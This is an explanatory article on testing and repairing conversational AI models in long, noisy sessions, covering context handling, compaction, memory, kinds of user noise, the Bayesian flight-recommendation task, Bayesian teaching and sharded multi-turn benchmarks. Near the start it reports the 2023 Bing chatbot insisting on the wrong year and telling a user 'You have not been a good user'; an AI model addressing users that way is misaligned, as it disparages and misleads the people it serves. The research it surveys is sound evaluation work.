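# Testing and Repairing Conversational Models in Long, Noisy Sessions

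## How a conversational model keeps track of a session

A conversational AI model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has been trained on a large amount of text and writes replies piece by piece. People seldom get all they need with one message. They ask, read the reply, correct it, change the subject and change their minds. A useful model has to make its later replies fit what has happened earlier in the conversation. **Adaptation** is a change in the model's replies that follows from what the user has said or done earlier in the same conversation.

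Models are worse at keeping track of a session than their answers to single messages suggest. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) reports that leading models scored on average 39% lower when a simulated conversation revealed a task bit by bit than when they received the fully specified task at once. Explaining the drop is harder, and has to start with what the model reads at each point in the conversation.

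### From the Bing cap to 2026

The weakness became widely known in February 2023, when Microsoft let early users try a chat version of its search engine, Bing. Some of them soon posted long exchanges that had gone badly wrong. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* described one in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user." Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model.

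On 17 February Microsoft capped Bing conversations at five turns per session and fifty per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* defined a **turn** as one user question together with Bing's reply, and the word is still used that way. A **session** is one continuous conversation, from the first message until the user closes it or starts a new one. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the old conversation. Microsoft expected this to inconvenience few people, since most found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five days later it was already changing the limits, according to Search Engine Land. The cap kept users away from the turns where the trouble began but did not help explain what caused it.

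Users still meet a milder form of the problem. *Pourquoi ChatGPT finit-il (trop) souvent par faire exactement ce que vous lui …* (Claessens, 2026) introduces a video about it, published by the French technology site Clubic on 28 November 2026, with a familiar complaint. A user asks ChatGPT to be brief, or never to use bullet points, and some way into the chat it stops complying, although the instruction is still on the screen. The consequences can be more serious. In May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to simulated suicide and self-harm cases within long single conversations, where an earlier message can change the meaning of a later request.

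### What the model reads at each turn

Training sets a model's **weights**, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it turns input into output. Nothing the user types during a chat changes them. A company may use old chats to train a later model, but that does not affect the current session. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". The conversation seems continuous because the software around the model resends the earlier text with every new message.

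Take a user who is planning a week in Lisbon with her father, over thirty turns. The process runs as follows.

1. She sends her first message. The software puts a **system prompt** in front of it, which is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and passes both to the model.
2. The model writes a reply, and the software adds the reply to the transcript.
3. She sends her second message. The model reads the system prompt, her first message, its own first reply and her second message, starting again from the top.
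4. The cycle repeats, and the transcript gets longer each time.

All this text together is the **context**. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude, compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the text the model was trained on. The model can therefore adapt within a session only through the context. If the user mentions at turn 3 that her father cannot manage steep streets, the remark can affect turn 30 only if the words, or some later trace of them, are still in the input.

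Models process text in **tokens**, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. The **context window** is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request, including its new reply. It is a million tokens for most of Anthropic's current models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

Ordinary chats stay far below these limits. Suppose the Lisbon user writes 40 tokens a turn and the model answers with 400. When she sends her thirtieth message, the model reads 29 × 440 + 40 = 12,800 tokens, excluding the system prompt. That is about 6% of a 200,000-token window, so if the model has lost track of the steep streets by then, a full window cannot be the reason. The model's earlier replies account for 11,600 of those tokens, or roughly nine tenths.

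The model uses attention to draw on different parts of this text. As it produces each new token, it assigns weights that add up to one across the earlier tokens, then combines the information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. It repeats this many times in successive layers. One hypothesis about long sessions is that an early instruction gets less weight as more text follows it.

Some researchers are experimenting with weights that change during a conversation. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes CLIK, a system that turns context into a small set of additional weights. One variant generates a new set at every turn by rereading the original context and the entire history, so the computation per turn still grows with the length of the conversation. Even in this design, everything the model learns about its user comes from the transcript.

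### When the screen and the input differ

The model does not always receive the same chat that the user sees on the screen, so a tester can mistake a fault in the software for a fault in the model. In OpenAI's interface for developers, for example, a developer can put standing instructions in a separate field of the request and let OpenAI's servers supply the earlier turns. According to OpenAI's *Text generation*, that field applies only to the current request, so instructions from previous turns are not carried over. If a tester sends "never use bullet points" in that field only at turn 1, the model will appear to forget the instruction at turn 2 because the second request does not contain it.

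Many models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before they reply. By default, Anthropic removes these steps from earlier turns for its older models and keeps them for most of its newer ones, so two models may receive different inputs for the same visible conversation.

The context window also has a size limit. When a conversation outgrows it, a chat program can drop the oldest messages or replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, which developers call **compaction**. Anthropic's Claude app compacts conversations automatically for paying users who have code execution switched on. If the summary leaves out the father's trouble with hills, no model can take account of it from the context that remains. It is safest to record the exact input at every turn and, when a reply goes wrong, to check first whether that input included the sentence that should have prevented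 the mistake.

Keeping track of a session is more complicated when the model can also carry information over from earlier chats, as ChatGPT can. The first version of this feature, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates to April 2024, saved a fact when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since April 2025, a background process has drawn on past chats without needing a cue. The version that OpenAI released in June 2026 also updates stored information as time passes, so a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Without such updates, a user who is back home and asks for a takeaway may get a list of places in Singapore.

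This memory is added to the context of a new chat, and it can make a model look better or worse in a test than it is. If ChatGPT already has a note that the father walks with difficulty, a suitable plan at turn 1 doesn't show that it adapted during the session. An outdated note can make a model look inattentive when it is following what the software gave it. Testers therefore do best to switch memory off or supply the same memories in every condition they compare.

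### What grows together in a long chat

By turn 30, the Lisbon conversation has more turns and more tokens in its context than it had at turn 3. The context also contains more of the model's own writing, and noise has had more opportunities to enter. **Noise** is input that is irrelevant, garbled, inconsistent or misleading about what the user wants.

Trouble grows over a session partly because every further message is another chance of a slip or a digression. The kind of trouble also changes. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 English dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, by user behaviour, and 22.6% fell into one of six "non-ideal" classes. Incomplete requests, the most common class, appeared at any stage, whereas changes of goal and outbursts of impatience came mostly in the later turns of complex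 conversations. The percentage should be treated as a rough estimate because it depends on a model's labels and each dialogue was given only one.

The four quantities rise together, so comparing early turns with late ones is not enough to show which of them causes the failures. In 2023, Microsoft explained the problem in terms of the number of questions. Anthropic describes "context rot", a loss of accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. Both explanations fit a long chat that goes wrong, but they suggest different repairs. Bing's five-turn cap could not have shown which explanation was right, because it limited all four quantities at once.

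A good test varies one of these factors and holds the others constant. This is fairly simple for noise, because the tester can replace a digression with an on-topic message of the same length in the same place. To study the effect of the model's own text, the tester can keep the user's messages and replace the model's earlier replies with better ones of equal length. The number of tokens is harder to isolate. Unrelated padding adds noise as well as length, so the padding has to be relevant but contain nothing new, such as a fuller description of hotels that the user has already accepted. The number of turns is harder still, because every extra turn normally adds a reply. The tester can fix the intermediate replies as a short acknowledgement and include the same words in the single-message version. Few experiments isolate one factor perfectly, so readers should check what else changed.

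### Four kinds of noise

The Lisbon user might produce each kind in a single line.

| Kind | What is wrong with the input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | It has no bearing on what she wants | "My neighbour's car alarm has been going since six." |
| Garbled | Typing, speech recognition or a bad paste has damaged the wording | "hotl nr teh rivr 3 nihgts not to exp" |
| Inconsistent | It conflicts with an earlier message and leaves open which one holds | "As I said, 200 euros a night at most", after a limit of 120 at turn 4 |
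| Misleading | It is clear and on topic, but points away from what she needs | "Lisbon is flat, so Dad can walk everywhere." |

Researchers classify noise differently. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models ask for clarification when they should, simulates six types of user. Three of them, the off-focus, the contradictory and the factually wrong, correspond closely to irrelevant, inconsistent and misleading noise. None produces garbled text. A fourth type gives vague answers such as "Sort of, I guess." Vagueness is better treated separately from noise, because the user has not yet given the needed information, and a good question may draw it out.

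A change of mind needs the same care. If the Lisbon user writes at turn 18 that she and her father have settled on Porto instead, the model ought to follow that message, because it is the best available evidence of what she wants. This holds even though Yang and colleagues count a switch of goal among the non-ideal behaviours, and it may well be difficult for a model to handle. The remark about 200 euros is different, since she seems to believe that she has said so all along. The wording alone does not always distinguish a change of mind from an error, so the test designer has to decide what the user wants at each turn before classifying any message as noise or new information.

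*MT-OSC* (2026) found most public multi-turn datasets relatively clean and had to add its own noise in the form of repeated turns, filler words and diversions. A high score on a clean dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will cope with a noisy session.

### Plateau, decline and adapting to the wrong thing

Long sessions go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A **plateau** occurs when a model stops adapting although new evidence keeps arriving. Suppose that by turn 8 the model has removed the steep streets from the Lisbon plan and found hotels within the budget. The user then turns down a different museum at turns 10, 14 and 19, explaining each time that her father finds them tiring. At turn 25 the plan contains as many museums as before. The replies have not become worse, but they have stopped improving. If she had said nothing more about her tastes after turn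 8, the unchanged plan would have been appropriate and would not count as a plateau.

In a **decline**, the replies become worse than they were earlier, or worse than in a short control conversation. The model has avoided steep areas since turn 3, but at turn 26 it recommends a hotel at the top of Alfama, one of the steepest quarters of the city. This reply is worse than the earlier ones. The control is necessary because some sessions are poor from the start. If the model never produces a decent plan in thirty turns, but produces one at once when the user states all her wishes in a single message, comparing replies within the session will show no drop, even though the long conversation gave her a worse result.

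The third failure is **adapting to the wrong thing**. At turn 12 the user asks for one vegan restaurant because a friend will join them on the Thursday. From then on, every restaurant in the plan is vegan. The model has responded to something she said, and its replies have changed consistently, but it has misjudged who the request was for and how long it applied. Misleading noise can cause the same failure, as when the model puts the hills back into the itinerary after the remark that Lisbon is flat.

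One session may contain all three failures, and an average score over thirty turns will not separate them. To detect a plateau, a tester needs a record of when each new piece of evidence arrived. Detecting a decline requires comparing replies with earlier ones or with a control. Adapting to the wrong thing is the easiest failure to miss, because a test that measures only how much the replies change in response to the user would count the vegan itinerary as a success.

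## Measuring whether a model adapts to its user

A tester needs to know what the user wants, and how much of that an attentive assistant could have worked out by a given turn, to judge whether the model's replies have changed in the right direction and by enough. Ordinary chats don't reveal either, so researchers invent users with preset tastes and compute what a perfect reasoner would infer from their behaviour.

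*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) introduced a flight-booking test of whether a model adapts to its user, and later studies have reused it.

### The flight task

In each of five rounds, a model receives three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one to a simulated user. The user replies that the recommendation was correct or names the flight she prefers. She never describes her preferences, so the model has to infer them from her choices.

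Four numbers make up each simulated user, one for each feature. Each number is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 means a strong preference for low values (early, short, direct, cheap), 1 means a strong preference for high values and 0 means indifference. That allows 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything gives 624. The flights' features also run on a scale, from 0 to 1, and the user's **utility** for a flight is a weighted sum:

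U(flight, θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄

Here θ stands for the user's four numbers and the x's are the flight's four features. The user always picks the flight with the highest utility and breaks ties at random.

Suppose a user strongly prefers cheap flights (a weight of −1 on price), weakly prefers short ones (−0.5 on duration) and cares about nothing else. Flight A is long and cheap (duration 0.9, price 0.1), flight B is short and expensive (0.2 and 0.7), and flight C is in between (0.4 and 0.4). Their utilities are −0.55, −0.80 and −0.60, so she picks A. If she gave price and duration equal weights of −1, the utilities would be −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8, and she would pick C. Her choice of A is therefore evidence against equal weights, but it is also consistent with caring only about price.

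The **Bayesian Assistant** carries out this elimination for all 624 users at once. It is a conventional program, with no language model in it. It begins by giving every possible user the same probability, and after each choice it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ = P(choice | θ) × old belief in θ ÷ (the sum of the same product over all possible users)

P(choice | θ), the **likelihood**, is 1 if a user with tastes θ would have made that choice from those three flights, and 0 if not. The assistant then averages θ over its beliefs and recommends the flight that scores highest for this average user. Qiu and colleagues treat the assistant's accuracy as the upper limit for any system that sees the same choices. This limit is approximate because the flight with the highest expected utility is not always the one most likely to be the user's favourite.

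One recommendation per round would be a very noisy measure, so after each round the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it feedback. These tests branched off from the main conversation and left nothing in the context of the next round. This branching is worth copying in similar tests.

### A belief update by hand

A smaller example shows how the ideal learner responds to a contradictory choice. Suppose there are only two kinds of user, choosing between a cheaper flight and a faster one. Price-minded users pick the cheaper flight and time-minded users pick the faster one, but each kind mistakenly picks the other flight one time in ten. The assistant starts by treating the two kinds as equally likely.

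In the first round, the user takes the cheap, slow flight. The belief that she is price-minded becomes (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. In the second round, she takes the cheap flight again, and the belief rises to (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.988. In the third round, she takes the fast, expensive flight, and the belief falls back to 0.9.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Each choice multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so they go from 1:1 to 9:1, then 81:1, then back to 9:1. The contrary choice cancels one of the earlier ones. The assistant should keep recommending cheap flights, but with less confidence than before. A model that switches to fast flights after round three has overreacted, even though it is responding to the user's latest choice.

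The Bayesian Assistant makes no allowance for slips, so after the first choice it is certain that the user is price-minded. If the third choice was a slip, the assistant gives the true user a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. With only two candidates, it has then ruled out both, and the formula divides by zero. With 624 candidates, another user may happen to fit all the choices, and the assistant will settle on the wrong person. Making no allowance for slips does no harm as long as simulated users never slip, but it matters a good deal with real users.

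### What the models scored

The table gives the percentage of new flight sets on which each assistant picked the user's favourite. Random guessing would score 33%. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 | +3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 | +13 |
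| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 | +7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 | +6 |
| People | 39 | 47 | +8 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 | +23 |

Five of the eight models gained three points or fewer. They plateaued even though the later rounds contained more to learn, as the Bayesian Assistant's rise from 58% to 81% shows. The larger models adapted somewhat. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than half of the Bayesian Assistant's gain, but still finished 23 points below the ideal.

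To test whether the models learn like the assistant but more slowly, Qiu and colleagues extended the conversation to 30 rounds for Gemma 2 9B. It scored 37%, the same as after five rounds. It scored 39% when asked to reason step by step, and 36% when bare numbers replaced the flight descriptions.

Two other variants suggest that a flat score has more than one cause. In the first, the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's tastes, so it didn't have to infer them. It still scored only 38%. In the second, they asked Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then fed the ratings into the Bayesian Assistant's formula. The formula's recommendations were right 48% of the time, against 37% when Gemma chose for itself. So Gemma had learned something about the user but was poor at weighing four features against each other. A tester who finds a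 flat score should run the same two checks before concluding that the model has not learned.

An assistant can fall far below the Bayesian standard and still adapt to its user no worse than a person does. The researchers recruited 720 people to act as the assistant, fifteen for each of 48 simulated users. These participants improved by 8 points, a statistically significant gain, but ended well short of the Bayesian standard of 81%. Many seem to have relied on simple rules such as always taking the cheapest flight. Their scores are less precise than the models' scores because they come only from the flights shown in the rounds.

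### When a good first guess looks like adaptation

The same models looked much better when the users were real people. In a separate experiment, 500 participants stated their preferences and then chose flights in five rounds. The original, untrained models predicted these choices well from the start but did not improve over the rounds.

They could do this because people's tastes are predictable. Most participants wanted cheaper flights, and a model can learn to expect that from text about travel in its training data. An expectation held before any evidence about a particular user is called a **prior**. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro about a user it had no information on, it leaned towards cheap, short and early flights. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), by two members of the same team, describes this as falling back on simple heuristics,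 like assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

If 80 out of 100 users want the cheapest flight, a program that always recommends the cheapest is right for the same 80 users in round one and round five. It learns nothing about any user and fails the other 20 every time. A second program starts by guessing randomly between two flights and learns from the answers, improving from 50% to 80%. Both programs finish with the same score, but only the second has adapted to its users.

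This explains why the 624 simulated users include people who like long, expensive flights with two stops. For every user who wants low prices, another wants high ones, so assuming typical tastes doesn't help a model. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose tastes matched those that participants had stated, Gemma 2 9B scored about 60% instead of 37%, even though the model was unchanged. Across the full set, accuracy fell as users' tastes moved further from the model's prior assumptions.

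The effect is harder to spot outside the laboratory. If the Lisbon traveller mentions her father's age and the model leaves out steep streets, it may be using her remark about his walking, or it may treat every elderly parent that way. The simplest precaution is to score the model before it has seen any evidence about the user and report the improvement over that score. Reporting results for unusual users separately also helps. A stricter check is to give the model one user's history and have it recommend to another user with different tastes. If the score does not fall, the history was not improving the recommendations.

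In the tests with people, Gemma beat every other system before the first round on new flight sets scored by the participants' stated preferences, but it got worse as the rounds went on. Its prior was more accurate than the conclusions it drew from the evidence, so a one-round test would have shown strong performance but not the decline that followed.

### Whether newer models still plateau

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini are old models by the standards of late 2026, and the table includes no models trained to reason at length before replying. Results for such reasoning models depend on how explicitly the test presents the problem.

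Modern reasoning models largely avoid this weakness when the problem is fully laid out. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a list of invented protein classes with a starting probability for each, let them choose experiments, and asked for new probabilities as the results came in. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more results. With tools for running code, they also came close in cases that have no exact formula. So if a strong reasoning model plateaus, inability to do the calculation is no longer a good explanation. But the models in this study were told what the possibilities were and asked to keep track of them, while the Lisbon traveller provides neither the list nor the instruction.

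Results are less encouraging when a model has to notice for itself that a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on multiple-choice questions about changing preferences. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, where guessing would give 20%. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on ones that had stayed the same, by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors were random. Models therefore favor the outdated preference only slightly, and most of the errors must have some other cause. Reasoning made little difference to this bias. OpenAI's reasoning models picked the outdated answer in 28.7% of their errors, and its other models did so in 29.9%.

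Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, come closer to the flight task, with real people and recent models. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of each person's later choices from the 13 choices and 71% from the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions. GPT-5.4 gave similar results. A current model can evidently get useful information from a few choices, sometimes more than people put into words. The study is weaker evidence about adaptation within a session, because the model received the choices all at once. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, and in some pairs one lottery was plainly better, so part of the 74% must reflect what nearly everybody prefers.

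*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault, reacting too strongly. It tested seven open models, again from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, by showing them the flips of a biased coin one at a time. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is (1 + heads) ÷ (2 + flips), or 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. Small models' estimates stayed too close to one half, while larger models' estimates often moved further towards 0 or 1 than the evidence justified. A test that rewards any movement in the right direction would rank these larger models above the ideal learner.

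Samanta and colleagues also had the models use as many as 50 of a film viewer's ratings to infer which of four types the viewer belonged to and predict the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models recognised the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The same was true of Gemma in the flight task. Small models' results in the coin-flip task also depended on whether the flips came one per turn or all in a single prompt.

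In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the flight task to use eight features and let GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash question the user before recommending a flight, with a penalty for each question. A model may score well on this version by asking good questions rather than by learning from observation.

None of these studies reruns the original five rounds on a leading model of late 2026, so the flat scores are good evidence only about small and medium-sized models of 2024 and 2025. The task is cheap to run, and comparing results with reasoning on and off would show whether a model that can do the update also does it without being asked.

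### Bayesian teaching

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to adapt. They used **supervised fine-tuning**, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the replies in a set of example conversations. They varied who wrote those replies.

In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples knows the user's tastes and always recommends the right flight. In Bayesian teaching, the replies come from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Each method used 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. Training took about an hour per model on four GPUs. The table shows percentage accuracy after the final round.

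| Task and model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
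| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

On flights, Bayesian teaching closed 39 points of the 44-point gap between the original Gemma and the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma's curve also changed shape, now rising from 57% after the first round to 76% after the fifth, almost parallel to the assistant's.

The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though the oracle never makes mistakes. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones, follow from the evidence in the conversation. The oracle's first recommendation is correct before the user has chosen anything, so a model that imitates the oracle learns from right answers that the evidence does not support.

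The researchers tested two less interesting explanations on Gemma. The first was that any errors in the examples would help by preventing the model from memorising them. But when the oracle recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly the assistant's error rate, the trained model reached only 45%. The second was that the benefit came from the assistant's starting assumption, which matched how the researchers had sampled their users. When they gave the assistant a starting assumption opposite to Gemma's, the trained model still reached 66%. The starting assumption therefore accounts for some of the gain, but not most of it.

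The hotel and shopping results matter more in practice because the models had trained only on flights. Hotels are an easy transfer, with four features and the same kind of user. The shopping task uses real products with long descriptions, and its users want things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Nobody can write down an exact Bayesian Assistant for that. Models trained directly on shopping did better still, at 81% to 84%, so the transfer is substantial but incomplete. In all three tasks, the user reacts to a short list of options every round. It is unknown whether the skill carries over to free conversation or to the larger reasoning models.

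### Users who contradict themselves

The 500 participants were told to choose according to the preferences they had just stated, but their choices matched those preferences only about 60% of the time. An assistant that knew their stated preferences perfectly and applied the utility formula without error would therefore have mispredicted about 40% of their choices.

Some of this is surely inattention, and some may come from the formula, which is a weighted sum of four features. A person can want a cheap flight and still refuse any departure before six in the morning, and no set of four weights can represent that refusal. In either case, 81% is not a fair target with users like these, and the test needs a ceiling based on how consistent they are.

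With human users, both the Bayesian-taught and the oracle-taught models improved over the rounds, and the Bayesian-taught ones did better. They clearly beat the untrained models in only some model families, because the untrained models had such good priors. The advantage of Bayesian teaching over the original Gemma was larger among the 40% of participants who stuck to their stated preferences in at least four rounds.

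The Bayesian-taught models also beat the Bayesian Assistant itself. As the worked example shows, this can happen because the assistant treats every choice as proof, so one slip can permanently rule out the correct hypothesis about the user. In simulations where Qiu and colleagues made users pick a wrong flight with a set probability, the taught Gemma outperformed the Bayesian Assistant at every noise level between 10% and 60%. Because an ideal learner is ideal only for the kind of user it assumes, the likelihood used in tests with real people should allow for slips, as the 0.9 and 0.1 did above. A tester can estimate the slip rate by showing people the same options twice and counting how often they change their answer.

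### Looking inside the trained models

A model might imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming any estimate of the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (October 2026) investigated this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, using the original, oracle-taught and Bayesian-taught versions of Gemma 2 9B. Their main score is how often a model's fifth-round recommendation matches the Bayesian Assistant's. The Bayesian-taught model matched it 84% of the time, the oracle-taught model 69%, and the original close to the one in three expected from guessing.

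They then made some of the user's choices random. One random choice did not significantly change either trained model's agreement with the assistant, but three reduced it. Shuffling the earlier rounds had no significant effect, which is correct because Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order.

Agreement with the ideal learner is useful only to the extent that the learner's own recommendations are accurate. The learner found the user's true favourite 81.1% of the time in the ordinary and the shuffled conversations, but 68.3% of the time with one random choice and 42.0% with three. By the fifth round it has four earlier choices to learn from, so three random ones leave only one or two that reflect the user's tastes. A model can follow the learner faithfully and still give bad advice, so noisy tests should report accuracy against the user's real tastes alongside agreement with the learner.

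Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the estimates themselves using **probes**. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply, to read a quantity from them. In the Bayesian-taught Gemma, probes recovered the assistant's estimate of the user's tastes from about the middle of the network on, most clearly from layers 15 to 25 of 42. They recovered a fainter estimate from the oracle-taught model and practically nothing from the original.

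That last result is hard to reconcile with the ratings from 1 to 5 that raised the original Gemma from 37% to 48%. The model may infer something about the user when asked to, but not while choosing flights. Simple probes like these can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

A model can encode an estimate of the user's preferences without using it in its replies. To test for this, the researchers overwrote the estimate by replacing part of the activations with a pattern typical of users who, say, strongly prefer long flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught one 0.52, so only the Bayesian-taught model clearly acted on its estimate.

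Next they put the probes' estimates through the Bayesian Assistant's formula. For the Bayesian-taught model, agreement with the assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly all of what it had inferred. For the oracle-taught model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so training on correct answers had left it with information about the user that it did not fully use.

The evidence is strongest for Gemma. Overwriting the estimate had less effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, although Bayesian teaching had improved the recommendations of both. Qwen may store the estimate in a form that this method does not overwrite.

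The Bayesian-taught model could keep a running estimate of the user's preferences and revise it each round, or it could reread all the earlier choices whenever it has to recommend. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of its attention so that only one of these routes remained open. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only reread, and to 56% when it could only use a running estimate. Neither route alone was enough to maintain the original agreement, but rereading seems to matter more. If so, such a model depends on the user's early choices staying in the context, and may lose much of its information about the user when the software drops or summarises them.

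## Turning a one-message task into a long conversation

The flight task tests whether a model learns from its user's choices, but it exists only as a conversation. To detect a decline, a tester also needs a control that presents the same task in a single message, with the same information and correct answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a simple way to make such pairs. They took tasks that models can usually solve in one message, cut each task into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal about one piece per turn. They call the pieces **shards**, and a test of this kind is a **sharded conversation**. The 39% drop that Microsoft reports comes from this experiment. A revised version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), appeared under the same title at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

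### Cutting up the task

One of the tasks is a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of elementary maths problems. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to get 60. Eight melt each hour, so his stock grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours.

The researchers prepared each task in four steps.

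1. **Segmentation.** A language model marks the parts of the instruction that each carry one piece of information. The parts must not overlap, and some words may belong to none of them. Tasks with fewer than three parts drop out.
2. **Rephrasing.** The model rewrites each part as something a user might type, so that it makes sense without the others. The part that contains the overall goal moves to the front.
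3. **Verification.** The researchers run the task ten times in its original wording, ten times as a list of shards, and ten times as a list in which all shards after the first are in random order. If either list scores below 80% of the original, they discard the task.
4. **Inspection.** They read what is left and edit, merge, split or reject shards by hand. Two of the researchers reviewed every task that went into the experiments.

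The manual work came to about three hours per 100 tasks. Jay's problem yields five shards, which amount to the following:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every quarter of an hour.

The first shard always states the goal, and the others should work in any order. Shard 2 doesn't affect the answer, but shard 5 changes it a lot. Without shard 5, the obvious answer is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, which looks complete but is wrong. A model that answers as soon as it has enough numbers for a calculation will often answer too early.

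### Running the conversation

GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, plays the user. This **user simulator** receives all the shards and the conversation so far. At each turn it reveals at most one shard, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it slightly. If the model under test responds to Jay's opening question by asking how many snowballs he needs, the simulator can reply that he needs 60.

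The model under test receives only what the task requires, such as a description of a database. Nobody tells it that the information will arrive in pieces or encourages it to ask questions, so the test measures its default behaviour.

After each reply, GPT-4o-mini sorts it into one of seven classes: an attempt at an answer, a single question, several questions, a discussion of the problem without a solution, different answers for different assumptions, a refusal, or an empty reply. Only attempts at an answer are scored. GPT-4o-mini extracts the answer from the surrounding text, and a task-specific procedure checks it.

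Suppose the model has been told about the 20 an hour and the 60, and explains at length that Jay will be ready in three hours. GPT-4o-mini extracts "3 hours", and the scorer marks it wrong because the correct answer is five. The simulated user then usually reveals another shard without objecting to the answer. If the model takes the melting into account and replies "five hours", the conversation ends as a success.

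Otherwise, a conversation ends when there are no shards left to reveal. Its score is the score of its best answer, so a model may get five attempts at Jay's problem, compared with one in the single-message version. This favours the sharded conversation, since a lucky early guess counts in full. But the stopping rule can also hurt a model, because if it responds to the last shard with another question, it gets no further turn to answer.

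Two of the six tasks, writing captions and writing summaries, work more simply. The model must produce a new version at every turn, and choosing the user's messages does not require a language model.

Because GPT-4o-mini does three different jobs in the test, its errors could account for part of the measured loss. To check this, Laban and colleagues read simulated conversations from the other four tasks by hand. The paper gives the number as 200 in one place and 100 in another. The user's messages revealed exactly one complete shard 96% of the time and suited the conversation 98% of the time. The classification was right in 95% of cases and the extraction in 97%. Some errors did no harm, because the simulator corrected itself later or a later extraction succeeded. About 98% of the conversations were valid as a whole.

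Even if that last figure comes from only 100 conversations, the true rate of spoiled conversations is unlikely to exceed about 7%, which is far too low to explain a 39% loss. However, the audit shows only that the simulator followed its instructions, and real users may behave differently.

### What the two controls rule out

The **single-message control** comes in two forms. In **FULL**, the model receives the original instruction, which checks that it can do the task at all. If it cannot solve Jay's problem in the original wording, its failure in a conversation is not evidence that the conversation caused the failure.

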